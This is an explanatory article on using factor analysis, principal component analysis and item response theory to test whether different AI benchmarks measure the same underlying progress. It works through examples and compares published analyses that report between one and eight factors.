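# Factor analysis of AI benchmark scores as a test of whether different metrics measure the same progress

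## What is a latent factor in benchmark scores, and how is it computed?

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that describe the correlations among many measurements using a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Psychologists devised it in the early twentieth century to analyze school marks and mental tests. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to AI models, treating the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, programming exercises or graduate-level science questions. A benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right.

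A single benchmark score is an unreliable measure of what a model can do. As Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and trivial rewording can change the result. Several benchmarks together should be more reliable because their separate faults should partly cancel, but that depends on what the benchmarks have in common. The question behind most of this work is therefore whether two metrics of AI progress that rise together confirm each other. They often do, but a child's height and vocabulary also rise together, and height doesn't measure vocabulary.

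### The score matrix and correlation

The computation starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, built one from 14 benchmarks and 39 models dating from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of its cells hold a score, since many early models were never tested on later benchmarks and developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software, has scores for 21%. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, avoided such gaps by testing 60 models on 44 tasks themselves.

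To correlate two benchmarks, take every model with a score on both. Express each score as a distance from that benchmark's average, measured in standard deviations; this is the standardised score, z. Then multiply each model's two z-values together and average the products over the N models:

r = Σ z₁z₂ / (N − 1)

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the models that beat the average on one benchmark also beat it on the other, by similar margins. The average scores themselves don't matter, so a benchmark with an average of 30% can correlate perfectly with one whose average is 85%. The correlation also depends on which models are included, and adding very weak models to the table raises nearly every correlation.

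### Spearman's finding, and where the analogy is weak

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported correlations among six measures of boys at a preparatory school: their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and tone discrimination. Psychologists now call this pattern a positive manifold. With the measures ordered from classics to music, the correlations also shrank almost without exception along each row and down each column of the table. A single factor shared by all six measures to different degrees would produce this pattern, and Spearman concluded that they had a "Function" in common.

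Spearman also found that papers in the same subject had something in common that papers in the other subject did not share. Two Latin papers correlated with each other at 0.66 and two French papers at 0.71, while the Latin papers correlated with the French ones at 0.59 on average. He estimated the correlation between what the Latin papers shared and what the French papers shared as 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86. The square of that is 74%, so about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to its subject.

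Test scores correlate more strongly across AI models than across people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, correlated 12 tests across 591 models and found every correlation positive, with an average of 0.73, against 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. Part of the gap comes from more precise measurement. Many of these tests have hundreds or thousands of questions and models do not tire, so random error weakens the correlations less. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and none measured spatial ability.

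The comparison with people is weakest in how the test-takers are chosen. A psychologist can try to test a random sample of schoolchildren, but models are, in Krakauer's phrase, "not independent draws from a distribution". Developers build new models on earlier ones and try to improve on them, so in a table that spans several years, the early models score low on most benchmarks and the later ones score high. This alone raises the correlations between benchmarks. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories train them with known benchmarks in mind. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that models, unlike people, have a known size that strongly affects most scores.

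Many models are also near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and reached 591 by removing models with nearly identical scores, then those with similar names and the same size. Their results hardly changed in looser samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that duplicates had little effect. But the 591 models still share ancestors, training text and a trend of improvement over time, so they provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

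### Principal component analysis

The simpler way to condense a score matrix is principal component analysis, or PCA. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as a technique that replaces the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones that successively maximise variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The analyst standardises the scores on each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

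Computing the components starts with a square table R of the correlations between benchmarks, with a row and a column for each benchmark and 1s on the diagonal. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of R, which is a list of numbers that all change by the same factor when multiplied by R. That factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the component's variance. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K, and the first component's share is its eigenvalue divided by K.

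Krakauer applied principal component analysis to the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, so the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Its five weights were all between 0.44 and 0.46, so it is nearly a plain average of the standardised scores.

Krakauer calls those weights loadings, but a benchmark's loading usually means the correlation between its scores and a component or factor. For a principal component, that correlation equals the weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. By this convention, Krakauer's loadings are about 0.93 to 0.98, so a reader who mistook the weight of 0.45 for a correlation would badly underestimate how closely each benchmark follows the component.

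### The common-factor model

PCA compresses the scores without any theory of where they come from. The common-factor model begins with such a theory. It treats each standardised score as a sum of two parts:

score = loadings × factors + unique part

The factors here are latent factors: nobody observes them, and the analyst infers them from the way scores vary together. When all or nearly all the benchmarks in a set load positively on one of them, it is a general factor. The unique part belongs to one benchmark alone. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the equation implies a structure for the whole correlation table:

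R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Ψ (psi) has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The zeros mean that the unique part of one benchmark is uncorrelated with the unique part of another, so any correlation between two benchmarks must come from the factors. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

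The squares of a benchmark's loadings add up to its common variance, the portion of its variance that it shares with the rest of the set. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 on a single factor has a common variance of 0.81 and a unique variance of 0.19. A factor's share of the total variance is the sum of its squared loadings on all the benchmarks, divided by the number of benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac obtained a sum of 7.87 for their general factor over 12 tests, so it accounted for 65.6% of the total variance.

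Unique variance includes the effects of mislabelled questions and awkward answer formats, but also any real skill that no other benchmark in the set tests. If a set contains only one coding benchmark, any skill specific to coding ends up in Ψ. Adding a second coding benchmark can turn that skill into a factor.

Maimon and colleagues estimated Λ and Ψ with principal axis factoring, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between ΛΛᵀ + Ψ and the observed correlations. The procedure starts with a guess at each benchmark's common variance and puts these guesses on the diagonal of R in place of the 1s. The eigenvectors of this altered table give loadings, which are used to improve the guesses, and the process repeats until the estimates barely change.

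PCA differs from factor analysis in leaving the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table, so it treats all of a benchmark's variance as shared with the others. Kearns describes it as the factor model with the error term set to zero. Suppose that four benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5. A single factor with loadings of √0.5 reproduces these correlations exactly and accounts for 50% of the variance. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and accounts for 62.5%. The extra 12.5 points are unique variance included in the weighted sum. With 44 benchmarks at the same correlation, the component's share would be 51%, so the inflation matters mostly for small sets with moderate correlations. Krakauer's five benchmarks correlate so highly that the inflation is only two or three points.

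Maimon and colleagues give another reason to avoid PCA: one erratic benchmark with a large variance can dominate a component. Standardising removes much of this risk by giving every benchmark the same variance, but the mixing remains. Statistical software often lists PCA as an option under factor analysis, but Jolliffe (1986), in *Principal Component Analysis and Factor Analysis*, calls treating it as a special case of factor analysis "misguided". Factor analysis requires more decisions than PCA, because the analyst has to choose how many factors to keep (a retention rule) and which axes to express them along (rotation). Preacher and MacCallum, in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, warn that poor choices can have "drastic consequences" for what the results mean.

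Neither method establishes what a factor is. Spearman left the nature of the common element to "a later and very different task". Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which anyone can compute, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor will also appear when tests draw on overlapping samples of many small, independent processes. For AI models, possible causes include a common architecture, common training text and the fact that later models are better.

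### A worked example: four benchmarks in two pairs

Imagine two coding benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks. Within each pair the correlation is 0.8, and across the pairs it is 0.6.

| | Coding A | Coding B | Knowledge A | Knowledge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Knowledge B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

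This table is regular enough to solve by hand. The first component weights all four benchmarks equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0. The second contrasts coding with knowledge and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. The last two each contrast the two benchmarks within a pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The eigenvalues sum to 4, the number of benchmarks, so the first component explains 75% of the variance and the second 15%.

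The first component's 75% share mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks form one group or two. The average here is two thirds, and four benchmarks that all correlated at exactly two thirds, with no separate groups, would also give a first eigenvalue of 3.0. A common retention rule that drops components with eigenvalues below 1 would keep only the first component here, even though the table clearly shows two groups.

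A factor model can. Give every benchmark a loading of √0.6 (about 0.77) on a general factor and √0.2 (about 0.45) on a factor for its own pair. Within a pair the correlation comes to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and across pairs to 0.6, exactly as in the table. On this account 60% of the variance is general, 20% belongs to the pairs and 20% is unique to single benchmarks. The component's 75% turns out to be made of all three: 60 points of general variance, 10 from the pairs and 5 unique. (Other axes would fit the table equally well and split the common 80% differently, so the 60 is a result of the chosen form as well as of the data.)

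Coding A and Knowledge A measure partly different things, even though each has a loading of 0.87 on the first component, so they are not simply two confirmations of the same progress. If that component alone explained their correlation, it would be 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75. The actual correlation is 0.6, so each accounts for only 36% of the variance in the other. Spearman's formula for the Latin and French papers gives 0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75 for the correlation between what the coding pair shares and what the knowledge pair shares. That is substantial agreement, but a model can still be much better at coding than at knowledge, or the reverse.

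A model's residual score is its actual score minus the score that the general factor predicts for it. For example, a model might score 1.5 standard deviations above average on both coding benchmarks and 0.5 above on both knowledge benchmarks. If the first component is used to estimate the general factor, the predicted score is 1.0 standard deviation above average on all four, so the model's residuals are +0.5 on each coding benchmark and −0.5 on each knowledge benchmark. If one standard deviation on Coding A were 20 percentage points, the model would score 10 points higher there than predicted. When residuals on several benchmarks rise and fall together across many models, those benchmarks share a residual factor.

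Removing the first component creates an artificial correlation of −0.6 between the coding and knowledge residuals in this example. The component is an average, so each model's four residuals must sum to zero, and a model with positive residuals on some benchmarks must have negative ones on others. If the analyst instead removes the general factor with loadings of √0.6, the correlation between coding and knowledge residuals is zero, while the two members of each pair still correlate at 0.5. A negative residual correlation is therefore weak evidence that skill in one area comes at the expense of the other until one knows what the analyst subtracted.

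### Item response theory

Everything so far assumes a straight line between the factor and the score, and a percentage cannot follow a straight line for ever. Item response theory, which also comes from educational and psychological testing, replaces the line with an S-shaped logistic curve. It places test-takers and questions on one scale. In the version that Kearns adapts to benchmarks, the probability of a correct answer is

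p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

The test-taker's ability is θ (theta). The question's difficulty, β (beta), is measured on the same scale as ability and shifts the curve left or right. The discrimination, α (alpha), sets how steep the curve is, and c is the chance of guessing right, such as 0.2 with five options.

On a five-option question with a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 0 answers correctly 60% of the time, halfway between the 20% expected from guessing and 100%. If the question's discrimination is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds about 42% of the time and a model one unit above succeeds about 78% of the time. If the discrimination is 3, those rates become 24% and 96%, so the question distinguishes the two models much better. However, it barely distinguishes between models whose abilities are both well above or both well below its difficulty.

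The theory concerns single questions. Kearns carries it over to a whole benchmark by assuming that all its questions are equally hard, in which case the expected score is p itself. The assumption is crude for any benchmark that mixes easy and hard items, whose real curve will be flatter. Where it holds, a little algebra turns the curve back into a line:

log((p − c) / (1 − p)) = α(θ − β)

Ability now takes the place of the factor, and discrimination takes the place of the loading. In this model, equal gains in ability can produce unequal gains in score. With a discrimination of 1, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 60% to about 78%, while a rise from 3 to 4 lifts it from 96% to just under 99%. An analyst who factors the raw percentages will therefore count the second improvement as a small fraction of the first.

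## How many factors do benchmark scores contain, and why do analyses disagree?

Published analyses find between one and eight factors in benchmark scores. Some of this spread arises because the analyses cover different models and tests, but a good part of it comes from the analyst's choices about when to stop extracting factors and how to rotate the ones that remain. Two analysts could report one factor and two factors from the same score matrix, and both be right.

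### Five analyses

The oldest of the five analyses, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), covers 29 models from the GPT-3 period and 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The three-factor model fitted poorly, which they attributed to the small sample, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that also estimates the number of factors. It too produced three.

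However, the Bayesian method used the same 29 models, so it could not correct for anything unusual about them, and the reasoning factor depends on two outliers. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average on it. The next-highest model scored 1.0, and 23 of the 29 were below average. The two InstructGPT models account for 78% of the sum of the squared published scores. The factor may well reflect a real skill, but in these data it mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27.

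Ilić and Gignac analysed far more models, the 591 described earlier, on 12 tests. They expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists use for human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. A statistical model with those four factors beneath a general one failed because two of the factors had negative residual variances, which are impossible. They ended up with the general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and only one smaller factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

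A general factor explains a larger share of the variance in a more recent set of models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks, taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

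They also gave ten models three tests that psychologists designed for people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker infers the missing piece of a pattern. In the spatial working memory task, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens, with a penalty for reopening boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker works out a sorting rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the three tests as a group seem to follow the general factor.

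The results differed when the models saw the matrices as images. Scores on that version correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, among the six models with both scores. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that both tests measure an abstract visual reasoning ability that standard benchmarks often miss. That is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.09, which is based on ten models, and from 0.20 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.87, which is based on six.

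Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Some factors are well supported. For example, eight reading and summarising tasks load at 0.79 or higher on a factor for understanding documents. Others are weakly supported. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so no task shares more than about 14% of its variance with that factor. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

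The last analysis, in Huang and Gu's *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), uses individual questions. They fitted a three-factor logistic model to the right and wrong answers of 5,055 AI models on 858 questions. The questions come from Metabench, a selection from six older benchmarks, and the factors largely match the benchmarks the questions came from. One factor is tied mainly to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and another to HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. The third is tied to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Huang and Gu name the factors after these skills, but questions from one benchmark also share a format and writing style, so a factor that comes mainly from one benchmark could reflect either the skill or the format. GSM8K, for instance, asks for an open answer, while the other five benchmarks are multiple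 choice.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Basis for the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
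| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 questions | Stability and interpretability | 3, rotated |

### When to stop extracting factors

The retention rules in the fourth column of the table can give different numbers of factors even for a very simple score matrix. In the example with two coding and two knowledge benchmarks, the correlations were 0.8 within each pair and 0.6 across the pairs, which gives eigenvalues of 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

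The Kaiser rule drops components with eigenvalues below 1, because they explain less variance than a single benchmark does. It keeps one component in the example. Its main weakness is that random scores also produce eigenvalues above 1, because some benchmarks will correlate by chance. Maimon and colleagues' score matrix covers 60 models and 44 tasks. If the scores in a matrix of that size were purely random, more than a dozen eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be a little over 3. This doesn't mean their factors are noise, but the Kaiser rule alone could not have shown that they aren't.

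Another approach is to keep adding components until together they explain a target share of the variance. In the example, the cumulative shares are 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%. A target of 70% would keep one component, and the 85% that Maimon and colleagues used would keep two. The data don't determine the target, and a high one makes the analyst more likely to keep components that mostly reflect the unique variance of single benchmarks.

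With a scree plot, the analyst judges by eye how many components to keep. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the components before the point where the curve flattens out, like the rubble (scree) at the foot of a cliff. In the example, the curve flattens from the third eigenvalue onwards, which suggests two components. But the drop from 3.0 to 0.6 is so steep that another analyst might reasonably keep only one.

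The psychologist John Horn devised parallel analysis to deal with the noise that the Kaiser rule ignores. It has four steps:

1. Create a random score matrix with as many models and benchmarks as the real one, for example by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models.
2. Compute its eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this many times, and note the average or the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on.
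4. Keep the real components, from the first onwards, until one fails to beat its random counterpart.

Parallel analysis adapts to sample size, since smaller samples produce larger chance eigenvalues. But it is biased toward keeping too few components when the first eigenvalue is very large, as it can be for benchmark scores. Eigenvalues always sum to the number of benchmarks, so little is left for the later ones, while the random eigenvalues they must exceed still average 1. In the example, the last three eigenvalues sum to 1.0. The second is 0.6, below its random counterpart of slightly more than 1, so parallel analysis keeps one component however many models are in the table.

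A variant first replaces the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of common variance, as principal axis factoring does. In the example, these estimates would be 0.8, and the eigenvalues become 2.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. The second eigenvalue is larger than the value of about 0.1 from a random table of 100 models treated the same way, so this variant keeps two factors.

The same arithmetic applies to the single factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' data. A factor that explains 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks takes up at least 7.5 of the 10 units of variance, leaving at most 2.5 for the other nine components. To exceed a random eigenvalue above 1, the second component would need more than 40% of the remaining variance. If they used the standard version of parallel analysis, it could have missed a second skill of moderate size.

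Fit indices approach the problem from the other end. The analyst fits a model with a given number of factors, computes the correlations that it implies and compares them with the actual ones. One common index is the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures the total discrepancy between the two correlation tables, and N is the number of AI models. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated to reproduce them. By convention, a result of 0.08 or less is acceptable. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) measure how much better the factor model fits than one in which no two tests correlate. For both, 0.95 or more is acceptable.

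Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model met none of these thresholds, with an RMSEA of 0.26, a CFI of 0.70 and a TLI of 0.61. They had chosen three factors with the Hull method, which plots fit against the complexity of the model and picks the point after which more factors improve the fit only slightly. Because the method only compares the candidate models with each other, the one it picks can still fit badly.

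In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis pointed to one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.814. A two-factor model raised the TLI to 0.870 but gave HellaSwag a loading of 1.07, which suggested that the solution was unstable. Their final model has the general factor, the smaller knowledge and reading factor, and three pairs of tests whose residuals are allowed to correlate. It has a χ² of 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom, so its RMSEA is √[206.42 / (44 × 590)], or 0.089. That is still just above the conventional limit, but they accepted the model because the other indices were good and the correlations it reproduced were close to the actual ones.

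The final model includes three correlated pairs of residuals. The last pair was added after the software output indicated that it would improve the fit, so the model partly describes this particular sample. A correlated pair of residuals is also equivalent to a small factor that only two tests share. One could describe the same model as having one, two or five factors.

Fit indices can even conflict with each other. In the running example, the best one-factor model sets all six correlations to 0.67, which is off by 0.13 within the pairs and by 0.07 across them. The standardised root mean square residual, which averages such errors, is 0.07, within the usual limit of 0.08. But the model's RMSEA is about 0.47, which indicates a severe misfit. Benchmarks with high loadings have little unique variance, so even small errors raise RMSEA sharply.

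### Single questions, whole benchmarks and the number of models

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, proposed a measure that needs no cutoff. Their effective dimensionality, or ED, is

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If one component holds all the variance, ED is 1, and if K components share it equally, ED is K. For the four-benchmark example it is 16 / 9.44, or 1.7.

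Sha and Zhao computed the same ED, 1.7, for the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, using the scores of 4,576 models on its six benchmarks. They describe the leaderboard as having roughly two effective axes. But a single factor can also produce an ED of 1.7, as it does for four benchmarks that all correlate at two thirds, with no groups among them. On the leaderboard, the first component holds 75.6% of the variance. If the remaining 24.4% were spread evenly over the other five components, as it would be if each benchmark had the same amount of unique variance, ED would be 1.71. Sha and Zhao call ED an upper bound and a screening statistic rather than a count. It is most useful for comparing score matrices, or for seeing how the result changes when the analyst divides the same data differently.

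The number of factors an analysis finds depends heavily on whether it uses single questions or whole benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has an ED of 6.8 when Sha and Zhao use its individual questions and 1.1 when they use its 14 subject averages. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each question, so weakly correlated questions can produce strongly correlated averages. If every pair of questions correlated at just 0.13, two averages of 100 questions each would correlate at 100 × 0.13 / (1 + 99 × 0.13), or 0.94.

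Pass-or-fail scoring also adds spurious dimensions. For example, 90% of models might answer an easy question correctly and 10% a hard one, with every model that gets the hard one right also getting the easy one right. Both questions then fit a single scale of ability, but their correlation is only (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.09, or 0.11. Factor analysis of the raw answers may therefore separate easy questions from hard ones as if they tested different skills. Statisticians can correct for this by using tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying abilities correlate. In Sha and Zhao's data, the correction roughly halves ED.

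The estimated number of dimensions in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, falls under stricter tests. With 153 models, its raw ED is 29, the second highest of the 22 benchmark versions that Sha and Zhao examined. The tetrachoric correction lowers it to about 16. Only eight components exceed the threshold set by parallel analysis on shuffled results, and the eighth exceeds it by just 3%. Sha and Zhao then split the models into random halves and compared the components from each half. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, the second matched less well, at 0.69, and from the third onwards the average was below 0.5. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reliably reproducible.

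The number of models also limits how many factors an analysis can find, since ten models can differ from one another in at most nine independent ways. When Sha and Zhao reduced the 153 models to 10, the ED of BigCodeBench fell from 29 to 7 on the same tasks.

Finer units do not always produce more dimensions. On a benchmark of function calling, in which models must issue correct commands to other software, the second component accounted for 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% in the results for single items. When Sha and Zhao replaced the leaderboard's six scores with 43 subtask scores, ED rose from 1.7 to 4.5, but the number of models also fell from 4,576 to 188, so the finer scores may not be responsible for the whole increase.

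A count of factors therefore means little unless the reader also knows what was analysed (tasks or whole benchmarks) and how many models were included. The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found do not contradict the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found. Forty-four tasks, with several each for summarising, entailment and specialist knowledge, leave room for narrow factors that 10 broad benchmarks could not reveal.

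### Rotation: one general factor or two correlated skills?

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst still has to choose the axes. If each benchmark is a point on a map, with its loadings as coordinates, then rotating the grid changes every coordinate without moving the points. The correlations implied by the model also stay the same, because they depend only on the points' distances from the centre and the angles between them.

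In the running example, all four benchmarks load at 0.87 on the first component. On the second, the coding benchmarks load at +0.39 and the knowledge benchmarks at −0.39. An analyst would naturally call these components a general factor and a contrast between coding and knowledge. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes each benchmark's loadings to (0.87 + 0.39) / √2 = 0.89 on one axis and (0.87 − 0.39) / √2 = 0.34 on the other.

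| | First axis before | Second axis before | First axis after | Second axis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A and B | 0.87 | +0.39 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Knowledge A and B | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

After the turn there appears to be a coding skill and a knowledge skill, and the contrast has gone. Yet the fit is identical. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.60 across the pairs and 0.90 within them. (The actual figure within the pairs is 0.80. The excess is unique variance, which rotation does not remove.)

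This is an orthogonal rotation, so the axes stay at right angles and the factors stay uncorrelated. The most popular orthogonal method, Varimax, turns the axes until the squared loadings on each factor are as uneven as possible, so that ideally each factor has a few high loadings and many near zero. In the example it would choose the turned version. Varimax is good at producing factors that are easy to name, but for the same reason it tends to split a general factor across several factors.

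Huang and Gu applied Varimax to the Metabench questions. Their statistical model has a term for how easy each question is, but none for each AI model's overall capability. Any general ability must therefore be spread over the three rotated factors, so their result is not evidence against a general factor. Maimon and colleagues also treat their factors as uncorrelated, by convention.

An oblique rotation lets the axes move independently, so the factors can correlate. If the analyst fits common factors rather than components to the example, each coding benchmark can load at 0.89 on a coding factor and at zero on a knowledge factor, while each knowledge benchmark does the reverse. The two factors then correlate at 0.75, the value calculated earlier with Spearman's formula. This solution reproduces the table exactly, with correlations of 0.89² = 0.8 within the pairs and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 across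 them.

A bifactor model instead has every test load on a general factor, and lets groups of tests share further factors that do not correlate with it. Ilić and Gignac's final model is a bifactor model. So is the earlier solution of the example, where each test loads √0.6 on the general factor and √0.2 on a factor shared by its pair. That solution converts easily into the oblique version, where the coding factor equals 0.87 times the general factor plus 0.5 times the coding-specific factor, and the knowledge factor has the same form.

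"One general factor" and "two correlated skills" can thus describe the same scores, and more data of the same kind will not show which description is right. Three skills are usually not enough either, because a general factor has three loadings with which to reproduce the three correlations. Four skills have six correlations, which four loadings usually cannot reproduce unless a general factor really does describe the pattern, so it usually takes at least four skills to test for one.

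Burnell and colleagues' results can be read as evidence of either separate abilities or one general ability. They used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, and their abstract presents the three resulting factors as evidence that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling reproduces all three correlations, so the same numbers could have been published as a finding of general ability. With 29 models, neither reading is secure. The 95% interval around the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

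The correlation between two metrics of progress is a firmer basis for comparing them than whether they "load on the same factor", which depends on the rotation. Coding A and Knowledge A, for example, have a correlation of 0.6 in every version.

### Does the structure belong to the models or to the sample?

The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival evaluation method, raise a more basic objection to all of these analyses. They argue that factor analysis requires a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research offers neither. Human abilities have had much the same structure for as long as psychologists have measured them, whereas developers replace the population of models every few months. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability produces no differences between them and cannot appear as a factor. As evidence, the team cite the conflicting counts: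 three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study, one in an early version of Ilić's work, and two components in an analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

The objection is largely correct about the population, as Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor illustrates. Their sample included both models trained to follow instructions and models trained only to predict text. The instruction-trained models tended to score lower on this factor, with a correlation of −0.50. All 60 of Maimon and colleagues' models had received instruction training, so their data lacked this source of difference.

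The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, in the 188 models with detailed scores. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, it was about +0.50. Other correlations vary much less. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subpopulations Sha and Zhao tried.

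Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight factors stay stable when the set of models changes. When they removed a random 30% of the models, they found each factor again, within 14 degrees of its original direction. But random removal leaves the mix of models much the same. In a harder test, they estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The normalised squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Overfitting is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the error was also about 0.10 when they held out single models of any age. They conclude that the new models mostly move within the existing structure, but an error three or four times as large seems to allow for more change than they suggest.

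The objection is weaker where it relies on the conflicting factor counts. The published version of Ilić's analysis has a smaller factor besides the general one, and Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another. The one-factor and three-factor results are much closer than they look once one allows for the choice of rotation and the rule for how many factors to keep.

The ADeLe Team also find it inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three capabilities while calling their abilities jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. But abilities can be jagged even when one factor dominates. If a general factor explains 75% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the residuals still have half the standard deviation of the original scores (√0.25 = 0.5). On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the first component explains about that share of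 the variance, the model with the best average across the six benchmarks ranked 441st on MATH.

The dependence on the sample also matters more for some questions than for others. Progress is a difference between earlier and later models, so if the sampled models do not differ in an ability, the sample shows no progress in it. Factor analysis is reasonably suited to describing how existing models have come to differ, but poorly suited to listing what they can do or predicting how the next generation will differ.

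The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each ability a question demands. A model's level on an ability depends on which demands it can meet, so adding new models to the table does not change it. In a test with 15 models, this method predicted success or failure on questions from unfamiliar tasks with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is an advantage over factor scores from whole benchmarks, which contain no information about single questions. But abilities that experts define separately may still rise and fall together across models. Finding out how many of the 18 vary independently would require correlating them, and the result would again depend on which models were included.

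## How do observational scaling laws use a few dimensions to predict performance?

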